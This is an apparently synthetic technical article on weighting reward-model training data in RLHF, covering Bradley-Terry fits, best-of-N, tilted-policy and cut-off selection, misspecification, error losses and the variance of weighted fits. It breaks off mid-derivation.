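# Weighting reward-model training data for a downstream objective: bias and variance under correct and incorrect models

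## How reward models are fitted and then used

A reward model is a statistical model, now almost always a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models fit it to comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two responses. They then use the scores to choose among responses, or to train the language model to write responses that score higher. Training the language model this way is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in building chatbots.

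The ordinary fit gives every comparison equal weight, but a developer can give some comparisons more weight than others. One reason to do so is that the later step mostly deals with high-scoring responses, so a reward model that is accurate among those may be more useful than one that is accurate on average.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives an example of a preference pair. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths more. The other is a vague answer about light and "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator labels the first response as preferred. The preference pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and the label.

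According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers who collect such labels in bulk commonly ask annotators to mark their preference on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. The AI company Anthropic used eight points in its early work, which rules out ties. Developers usually reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training. Some datasets start from ratings instead: a judge scores each response by itself, and the developer pairs the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Other pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a developer can label a correct answer as better than an incorrect one. For an instruction like "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can generate one response with the instruction in the prompt and one without, and label the first as better. Many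 teams also have an AI system compare responses, because human data is slow and expensive to collect.

A label records only which of two responses was preferred, so the preferred response can still be bad. Labels also reflect the labelers' biases. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, for certain kinds of formatting and for agreement with the user's opinions.

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how judges choose, and the standard one comes from a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $p_i$, gives

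$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the judges evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Fitting the model means finding the parameters $\theta$ under which the observed labels are most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over its pairs, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the thing to maximise into a loss to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

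$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below.

A predicted comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt would not change any predicted comparison. The data therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, which may differ between prompts. This constant matters for some uses of the scores but not others.

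### Selection rules

A selection rule is a procedure that turns scores into an output. Lambert uses a table of made-up scores for five prompts with four responses each, which is enough to illustrate all the rules relevant here.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
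| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**Best-of-N** draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Here $N=4$, and for prompt 3 it returns response 1, which scores 0.9. A developer can show the selected response to the user, or collect the selected responses for many prompts and train the language model on them.

The **tilted policy** is gentler. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses.) In RLHF the developer usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, write the optimum as

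$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

so each response keeps its original probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that the four responses to prompt 3 are the only possible ones and start out equally likely. At a temperature of $\beta = 1$ their probabilities become 0.34, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.28, which is not much of a change. At $\beta = 0.2$ they become 0.67, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.25. As $\beta$ goes to zero the top response takes everything. Readers who go to the literature should check the convention, since Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, among others, use $\beta$ for the inverse and write $e^{\beta r}$.

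A **cut-off** keeps the top fraction of a pool. The best five of the twenty responses in the table are the 0.9 and the 0.7 from prompt 3, the 0.8s from prompts 2 and 4, and the 0.7 from prompt 1. None come from prompt 5, and Lambert warns that the rule can favour easy prompts. The selection also depends on the free constant in each prompt's scores. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5 leaves every predicted comparison the same, but it puts two of that prompt's responses in the top five and leaves prompt 1 with none. Best-of-N and the tilted policy don't have this problem, because they work within one prompt and the constant cancels.

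### Reference, target and the shape of the model

The reference distribution is the distribution of responses from which the training pairs came. The target distribution is the distribution of responses on which the reward model's accuracy matters afterwards. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which a developer first trains a language model to imitate example answers, then samples two responses per prompt from that model and has people compare them. The two distributions start out the same and drift apart as reinforcement learning proceeds. Past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality that people see stalls or falls, an effect known as overoptimization.

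How much the drift matters depends on whether the reward model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences exactly. If no setting does, the model is misspecified.

Suppose the true reward depends only on length and is $r^*(x) = x - x^2/8$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words. Quality then rises up to 400 words and falls after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line, $r_\theta(x)=\theta x$. Suppose also that every training pair compares a 300-word response with a 100-word one. Their true rewards are 1.875 and 0.875, a gap of 1, so judges prefer the longer response 73% of the time, and the line matches that rate perfectly with $\theta = 0.5$. The reward model would look perfect on any test that used the same kind of data. But if the candidates range from 100 to 700 words, best-of-N returns the 700-word response,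 whose true reward is 0.875, the same as that of the 100-word response, while the 400-word response has a true reward of 2.

If the pairs had compared 500 words with 700, the fit would have converged to $\theta = -0.5$. With unlimited data, a misspecified model converges to its best approximation, which depends on the comparisons in the training data. A model with a squared term would be correctly specified and would converge to the true curve in either case, given pairs at enough different lengths.

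Length is also a problem in practice. *BiasReducer* (2026) tracks mean word count, and the share of responses that a judge finds needlessly verbose, when reward models pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 candidates. Ackermann and colleagues treat misspecification as the normal case, with the true human reward generally lying outside the set of functions that the model can represent. The Bradley-Terry assumption may itself be wrong, whatever functions the model can represent. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course points out that preferences drift, depend on framing and can be intransitive. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can fit those preferences.

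A fitted reward model can be wrong because of variance or bias. If the fit were repeated many times with fresh pairs and fresh labels, variance would be the scatter of the fitted rewards across repetitions, and bias would be the gap between their average and the truth. In the length example, the standard deviation of the fitted slope is about 0.11 with 100 short pairs and about 0.011 with 10,000. But between 500 and 700 words, the true slope is −0.5 and the fitted slope is +0.5. That gap of 1 is bias, and adding more short pairs would not reduce it.

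### Weights, and why some of them are "risk-sensitive"

A weighted fit minimises

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of pair $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Equal weights give back the ordinary fit.

Suppose that half of the pairs in the length example are short (100 against 300 words) and half are long (500 against 700). With equal weights, the two halves cancel, so the best slope is zero and length has no effect on the score. If the long pairs get triple the weight, the slope becomes −0.24, which is still wrong but has the correct sign for long responses. If the model had a squared term, tripling the weight would not change the limit of the fit.

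Developers weight pairs for various reasons. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does it because preference data are noisy and come from many places, often with language models as the judges. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) computes one weight per pair so that retraining removes a reward model's reliance on surface cues. Ackermann and colleagues use weights to correct for the drift between reference and target. The weight that recurs in theory is $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor from the tilted policy, which Higuchi and colleagues put in front of a squared error. (The true $r$ is unknown, so they substitute an observed noisy reward or the output of an earlier model.)

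The name "risk-sensitive" for this weight comes from decision theory and control. Instead of the plain average of the reward, one can value a random outcome by its exponential, or entropic, utility:

$$U_\beta=\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[r]+\frac{1}{2\beta}\operatorname{Var}(r)\quad\text{for large }\beta.$$

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) gives the expansion, with $\beta$ again inverted. It also shows that $U_\beta$ equals the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which links the entropic utility to RLHF. For the four equally likely responses to prompt 3, the plain average is 0.575. At $\beta=0.2$, the entropic utility is 0.704 and the approximation gives 0.717.

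The variance enters with a plus sign, so of two sets of responses with the same average, the more spread-out one counts as better. "Risk-sensitive" therefore means risk-seeking here. The cautious version, common in control engineering, gives the variance a minus sign.

The weight on a small error in a response's reward is the derivative of $U_\beta$ with respect to that reward. This derivative equals the response's probability under the tilted policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.2$, an error on the response that scores 0.9 therefore counts 20 times as much as the same error on the one that scores 0.3. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a similar result for training objectives, but there the weight grows with an example's loss, so the examples that the model fits worst count most.

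### Objective mismatch

Most reward models are trained without any of this. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra called the problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions, but the most accurate predictor need not produce the best plans. They pointed out that in RLHF, developers train the reward model to agree with held-out comparisons, which it typically does 60–75% of the time, and then run reinforcement learning as a separate step, assuming that a better score in the first means a better result in the second. Their position paper argues more from the literature than from new measurements. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still reports that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee good downstream results.

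Weighting is one possible repair, but it may not improve the selected responses. If the reward model is correctly specified, the ordinary fit already converges to the truth, and uneven weights mainly make the estimate noisier. If the model is misspecified, the ordinary fit may be very inaccurate on the responses that selection favours, and weighting can improve accuracy there at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. Real reward models are presumably misspecified to some degree, and real datasets are finite. Whether weighting helps therefore depends on how large the model's error is compared with the noise that the weights add, for a given number of pairs and a given selection rule.

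## Which reward errors change what a selection rule picks

An error in a reward model does harm only if it changes which responses the selection rule picks. A terrible response's score can be badly wrong without doing harm, as long as it is still low. When two good responses are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one is picked.

Let $r(y)$ be the true reward of a response $y$ and $\hat r(y)=r(y)+e(y)$ the reward model's score, where $e$ is the error. The loss is the value of selecting with $r$ minus the value of selecting with $\hat r$. For small errors, its leading term is quadratic in $e$ under all three selection rules, because selecting with $r$ is optimal and the first-order change in value at an optimum is zero. The rules differ in which errors enter the quadratic term.

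### The tilted policy

RLHF maximises $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum. Writing $r$ in terms of $\pi_\beta$ and substituting it into $J$ gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi_\beta)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The policy built from the wrong scores, $\hat\pi$, is proportional to $\pi_\beta\,e^{e(y)/\beta}$. Let $K(s)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[e^{s\,e(y)}]$. The KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi_\beta$ is then $sK'(s)-K(s)$ at $s=1/\beta$. The expansion of $K$ starts with $s$ times the mean of $e$, plus $s^2/2$ times its variance. The mean cancels, which leaves

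$$J(\pi_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

The next term is the third cumulant of $e$ (a measure of skew) divided by $3\beta^2$, so the approximation requires errors that are small compared with $\beta$ on the tilted policy's responses. It is exact if the errors are Gaussian under that policy.

An error on a single response with probability $p$ contributes variance proportional to $p(1-p)$. For prompt 3 in Lambert's table at $\beta=0.2$, a small error on the best response therefore contributes about 7 times as much variance as an equal error on the worst.

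The loss here is the loss in $J$, which includes the KL penalty. The expected reward alone changes by about $\operatorname{Cov}(r,e)/\beta$, which is first order in $e$ and can have either sign. Scores that overrate good responses raise the expected reward, but they also move the policy further from the reference than is optimal for $J$.

For larger errors, the proof in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) interpolates between the true and fitted rewards and bounds the loss by a mean squared error under an intermediate policy. The expansion fails altogether if the errors' tails are so heavy that $\mathbb{E}[e^{e(y)/\beta}]$ is infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors.

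### A cut-off

Suppose a developer keeps the top fraction $q$ of a pool of responses, and the correct cutoff is a true reward of $t$. Selecting with the wrong scores keeps the same number of responses but replaces some just above $t$ with equally many just below it. Each misplaced response adds its distance from $t$ to the total reward lost.

If the errors move the cut from $t$ to $t+\delta$ on the score scale, a response with error $e$ lands on the wrong side when its true reward lies between $t$ and $t+\delta-e$. The density of rewards over that short interval is about $f(t)$, and integrating the distance from $t$ gives a cost of $f(t)(e-\delta)^2/2$. The number of kept responses stays the same only if $\delta$ equals the average error at the threshold, so the average of $(e-\delta)^2$ is a variance. Dividing by $q$ gives the loss per kept response:

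$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\frac{f(t)\,\operatorname{Var}(e\mid r=t)}{2q}.$$

The derivation assumes that rewards have a continuous density near $t$, and that neither this density nor the distribution of errors changes much over the width of a typical error.

### Best-of-N

With $N$ independent candidates, a small error changes the winner only if the top two are nearly tied. Any of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs could be the top two. For a given pair, the density for both rewards to be near $t$ and the other $N-2$ to be below it is $f(t)^2F(t)^{N-2}$, where $F(t)$ is the share of responses with rewards below $t$ and $f$ is the derivative of $F$.

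Suppose that the errors of the two differ by $d$. The worse one wins if the true gap is smaller than $|d|$ and points the other way, and integrating the gap over that range gives $d^2/2$. For two independent candidates with the same reward, the mean of $d^2$ is twice the variance of the error at that reward. Each pair therefore contributes one variance, and the total is

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\tfrac12N(N-1)\int f(t)^2\,F(t)^{N-2}\,\operatorname{Var}(e\mid r=t)\,dt.$$

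The conditions are the same as for the cut-off, but they must hold wherever the top candidates fall. A reward scale with only two values, such as right and wrong, violates these conditions.

When rewards and errors are Gaussian, the exact losses have closed forms that can be used as a check. In the table, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3.

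| Rule | Loss from the formula | Exact loss | Rewards where errors matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.045 | 0.045 | around 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Top 30% | 0.052 | 0.049 | at 0.52 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.079 | 0.074 | around 1.3 |

### Distorted scales and thresholds

In the formulas for the cut-off and best-of-N, the variance is among responses *with the same true reward*. If the reward model distorts the scale but keeps the order, so that $\hat r$ is an increasing function of $r$, this variance is zero. The loss is also zero, however large the distortion, because both rules depend only on the order. For the cut-off, this holds within one prompt, or across prompts if they all have the same distortion.

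Under tilting, the spacing between scores matters. Suppose the reward model's scores are all 1.5 times the true rewards. In the Gaussian example at $\beta=1$, this error lowers $J$ by 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 that the ideal tilted policy gains over the reference. A developer can correct it by raising $\beta$ by half, but changing $\beta$ cannot fully correct a distortion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

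When a developer keeps the top 30% of responses, the reward model needs to be accurate near the cut-off, about 0.52 standard deviations above average. Confusing a response 2 standard deviations above average with one 3 above doesn't change the selection, because both are kept anyway. This assumes that errors are small, and the expansion doesn't cover a terrible response with a huge score, which would also be kept. For best-of-16, confusing the responses at 2 and 3 standard deviations would matter, and accuracy near 0.52 would matter much less.

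### The weights that each rule implies

A natural weight for training is the density of the selected responses divided by that of the reference responses. Call this ratio $\omega(r)$.

For the tilted policy, $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ by definition. Under best-of-N, a response with reward $r$ wins if the other $N-1$ candidates fall below it, which has probability $F(r)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ candidates can win, so $\omega=N F(r)^{N-1}$. For a finite set of responses without ties, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a response's probability of winning as $F^N-(F^-)^N$, where $F^-$ is the share strictly below it and $F$ also includes the response itself. For a cut-off, $\omega$ is $1/q$ above the threshold and zero below.

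These ratios describe where the selected responses are, which isn't quite the same as where errors do harm. All three losses have the form

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\omega'(r)\,(e-\bar e)^2\big],$$

where $\omega'$ is the slope of $\omega$. The centre $\bar e$ is the average error under the tilted policy in the case of tilting, and the average error at the same reward for the other two. Where $\omega$ is flat, a slightly wrong score doesn't alter a response's chance of selection, however high that chance is.

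Exponential tilting is the only rule for which slope and height are proportional, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is the right weight on both counts. The slope for a cut-off is a spike at the threshold, so weighting everything above it by $1/q$ would focus most of the model's accuracy on responses that are comfortably above the threshold. Best-of-N lies in between. Its slope is $N(N-1)F^{N-2}f$, and with Gaussian rewards $f$ shrinks towards the top. The winner of best-of-16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but errors matter most around 1.3, because a candidate far ahead of the others wins despite a moderate error. Weights of $NF^{N-1}$ therefore put somewhat too much emphasis on the highest rewards, though they are much closer to the right weights than equal weights are.

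So no single set of weights suits all selection rules, and a developer who uses the same reward model to filter data and to run RLHF has two different targets.

Other work reaches similar conclusions for the tilted policy. Higuchi and colleagues start from the fact that the policy's value depends on errors in high-reward regions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) and *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) use the effect of errors on the policy to decide which comparisons to collect. For best-of-N and its softened version, Aminian and colleagues instead use a measure of error that ranges, depending on a parameter, from the mean squared error under the reference distribution to the largest squared error on any response. Such bounds don't require errors to be small, but the measure emphasises large errors wherever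 they occur, including at rewards that are never selected.

### Weights that depend on who won

Weighting preference pairs by something like $e^{r/\beta}$ requires choosing which response's reward to use. Using the winner's reward is a mistake, although it seems like the natural choice.

Take responses $a$ and $b$ with a true reward difference of $\Delta=r_a-r_b$. In a large dataset, $a$ wins a share $\sigma(\Delta)$ of their comparisons and $b$ wins $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Weighting by the winner's reward multiplies the first share by $e^{r_a/\beta}$ and the second by $e^{r_b/\beta}$. The Bradley-Terry fit sets the difference in scores to the logarithm of the weighted odds:

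$$\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,e^{r_a/\beta}}{\sigma(-\Delta)\,e^{r_b/\beta}}=\Delta+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}=\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)\Delta .$$

All fitted reward differences are too large by a factor of $1+1/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the better response in a pair with a true gap of 1 wins 73% of comparisons in the data but 88% after weighting, so the fitted gap is 2. At $\beta=0.2$ the factor is 6. More data would only bring the fit closer to the inflated values.

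If the model is otherwise correct, this inflation preserves the order of the responses, so it doesn't affect best-of-N, but it makes the tilted policy much worse. In the Gaussian example at $\beta=1$, doubling the rewards doubles the shift in average reward from 1 to 2 and quadruples the KL divergence from 0.5 to 2, so the net gain in $J$ drops from 0.5 to zero. At lower temperatures the result is worse than leaving the language model alone, even though the weight was meant to improve the tilted policy.

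The remedy is a weight that doesn't depend on which response wins, such as $e^{(r_a+r_b)/2\beta}$ or $e^{r_a/\beta}+e^{r_b/\beta}$. It multiplies both responses' shares of wins equally and cancels from the odds, so a correct model keeps its target. Noisy ratings can also cause bias. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, weighting a squared error by $e^{\text{rating}/\beta}$ raises every fitted reward by $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\beta$. A uniform shift is harmless, but the shift is uniform only if all ratings are equally noisy.

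Data collection can introduce the same asymmetry without any explicit weights. Pukdee and colleagues analyse datasets in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ candidates. If the developer draws the rejected response independently from the original distribution, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability among the chosen responses and its probability among the rejected ones. When each response is rare, this is about $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant. The fitted reward orders responses correctly, but the gaps between them depend only on their ranks. With $N=16$, the gap between the median response and the 90th percentile is 8.8, and the gap between the 90th and the 99th is 1.4. Tilting the original distribution with this reward at $\beta=1$ gives back the best-of-16 distribution.

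Developers more often pick the rejected response from the same $N$ candidates as the chosen one. With a perfect judge, the chosen response is then always the better one, and fitting keeps widening the score gaps as far as the model allows. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with bounded scores and a randomly picked rejected response, the result approaches the independent case at a rate of $1/(N-1)$.

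### Pooling responses across prompts

In several recent studies, experimenters generated and scored a large, fixed pool of responses once, obtained an external measure of each response's quality, and then computed which responses a selection rule would have picked. This separates selection errors from the effects of further training.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied selection by a cut-off applied across responses to many prompts. Their main experiment used HelpSteer, in which annotators rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. The squared error on a prompt's four ratings splits into an error within the prompt and an error in the prompt's mean score. They trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 prompts. The first used both parts, the second used shuffled prompt means, and the third left out the mean. They then used each version to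 select the top 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

The version without the mean was the most accurate within prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, it ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the version with correct means. Yet the responses it kept had an average rating 0.118 points lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). A model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.095 points. At both sizes, the average rating was lower for all five random seeds.

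The cut-off formula accounts for this. Suppose all scores for a prompt share an offset that is independent of the other errors and has variance $c^2$ across prompts. The offset doesn't change accuracy within prompts, but it raises the variance at the threshold by $c^2$ and the loss by $f(t)c^2/(2q)$.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order within every prompt. On 378 prompts, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a perfect one. Most of the gap between the original scores and a perfect selection came from keeping too many responses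 to some prompts and too few to others (0.36 to 0.48 points). Wrong order within prompts accounted for only 0.035 to 0.055 points.

Weighting preference pairs is therefore a poor tool for this kind of selection, because no choice of weights supplies the missing prompt-level offsets. The size of the problem depends on the data. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in ratings lies between prompts, so it is useful to know the prompt level. In a preliminary test, however, fine-tuning language models on the filtered data made no difference downstream.

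### Large errors at the top of the ranking

Best-of-N with a large $N$ actively searches for high scores, and some of those will be large errors, which the expansions don't cover. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with an identity that holds for errors of any size. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile $u$ within their prompt. The expected true reward under best-of-N is

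$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the best-of-N weight again, now in terms of the fitted scores, and it depends only on their ranks. At $N=64$, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ has little effect until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$, so a test with few candidates can miss it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that the true reward either moves in one direction as $N$ grows or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ can change direction no more times than $Q$ does, so a single peak is guaranteed only if $Q$ changes direction at most once.

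For large $N$, the true reward of the response best-of-N selects depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors are independent of the true reward, which has an upper limit, best-of-N still approaches the best possible reward when the errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the reward levels off below that limit. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the average for an unselected response, because extreme scores then come mostly from large errors rather than good responses. If errors are larger for bad responses, best-of-N can do worse than random selection even if the errors are Gaussian. In one simulation with such errors, best-of-N got worse with more candidates although the scores ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

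Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a simple version for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all Gaussian. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first rises with $N$ and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

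$$N^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000, so a modest difference in spread can determine whether anyone sees the decline.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, and the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance. They take this as evidence that accuracy may frequently decline in practice. They also tested a rule that estimates $N^\star$ from the scores and stops sampling there. On datasets where accuracy did decline, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N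 with fewer samples. However, for the main demonstration they chose the reward model with which accuracy declined particularly often.

Gui and colleagues found that selection rarely lowered accuracy. Using public pools with 32 responses per prompt, they compared the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses with that of all responses, for 13 reward models on five tasks. The top eighth was worse in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on the programming task MBPP+. For one model, accuracy peaked at $N=2$ and had dropped by 0.059 at $N=32$. For three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was any selection, by up to 0.171. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model given both the question and the answer showed a statistically supported decline.

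The two studies are compatible, because a wider spread among wrong answers may not cause a decline until $N$ is far above 32 or 256. The results of Gui and colleagues are more relevant to someone who uses a few dozen candidates, and they suggest that the top of the ranking is usually fine outside programming.

These results also weaken the case for measuring accuracy among the top responses separately. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to predict where a limit on $N$ would help on the other half. Accuracy in the top eighth predicted this with an AUC of 0.983 (the chance of ranking a case that needs a limit above one that doesn't). Ordinary ranking accuracy over all responses reached 0.972, and the difference was within the margin of error. Only 9 of the 130 test cases needed a limit, so the comparison is not very precise. Still, most reward models that ranked the top responses poorly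 also ranked responses poorly overall.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

The remaining quantity in the trade-off is the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model selection as a choice among responses whose true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain in average reward over the reference policy is at most

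$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the reference, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. They also construct a dataset and a policy that reach this order of growth. Beyond a certain point, optimising harder is useless without more data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judgement and labelled all the pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then evaluated these models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ reached at any $N$.

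For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. The fit was nearly the same for tilting (99.1%). It fell to about 95% when added noise flipped a third of the labels. The exact form is uncertain for this model, since $\log M$ fit almost as well without noise (99.0%) and slightly better with it. Either way, the peak grew very slowly with $M$.

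Going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%. Aouad and colleagues used equal weights throughout, but if unequal weights that make the data worth half as many comparisons have a similar effect, they would lower peak reward only slightly at that scale. A modest gain in accuracy where it matters for selection could outweigh that loss. But reaching the peak requires knowing the best $N$, which Aouad and colleagues found with the gold reward model. A noisier reward model could do more damage when $N$ or $\beta$ is fixed in advance.

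## Theory for a correct model: what weighting costs

If the reward model is correctly specified, weighting the training data changes only how much fits to finite datasets vary around the truth, and it almost always increases that variance.

### Why the limit stays the same

A weight that doesn't depend on which response wins cancels from the odds, so the best-fitting score difference for each pair is still the true one. A correct model produces all of these differences at the true parameters $\theta^*$. These parameters minimise each pair's average loss, so they also minimise any sum of the losses with positive weights.

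Weights computed from an earlier reward model also ignore the labels, as long as the developer fitted that model to other ones.

This is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the standard result that if the parametric model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood (the equal-weight fit) leads to the optimal model without importance weights.

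### The variance of a weighted fit

Start with a model that has a single parameter $\theta$. The information in a comparison, $I$, measures how precisely its label determines $\theta$. In the Bradley-Terry model it is

$$I=\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^2 .$$

A comparison is informative if $\theta$ strongly affects the predicted gap and the outcome is uncertain. The factor $\sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta)$ measures this uncertainty. It is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.10 for a gap of 2.

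Let $g_i$ be the derivative of pair $i$'s loss at the true parameter. Its average over possible labels is zero and its variance is $I_i$. The fit sets the weighted sum of derivatives to zero at $\hat\theta$, and expanding that sum around $\theta^*$ gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i I_i}.$$

With $n$ pairs, the numerator has variance $n\,\mathbb{E}[w^2I]$ and the denominator is close to $n\,\mathbb{E}[wI]$. Therefore

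$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,H^{-1}KH^{-1},\qquad H=\mathbb{E}[wI],\quad K=\mathbb{E}[w^2I].$$

This is called the sandwich variance because $K$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. The same formula holds for several parameters, with $I$, $H$ and $K$ as matrices. When the weights are equal, $K = H$ and the variance simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[I]^{-1}/n$.

For one parameter, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no other weights can do better:

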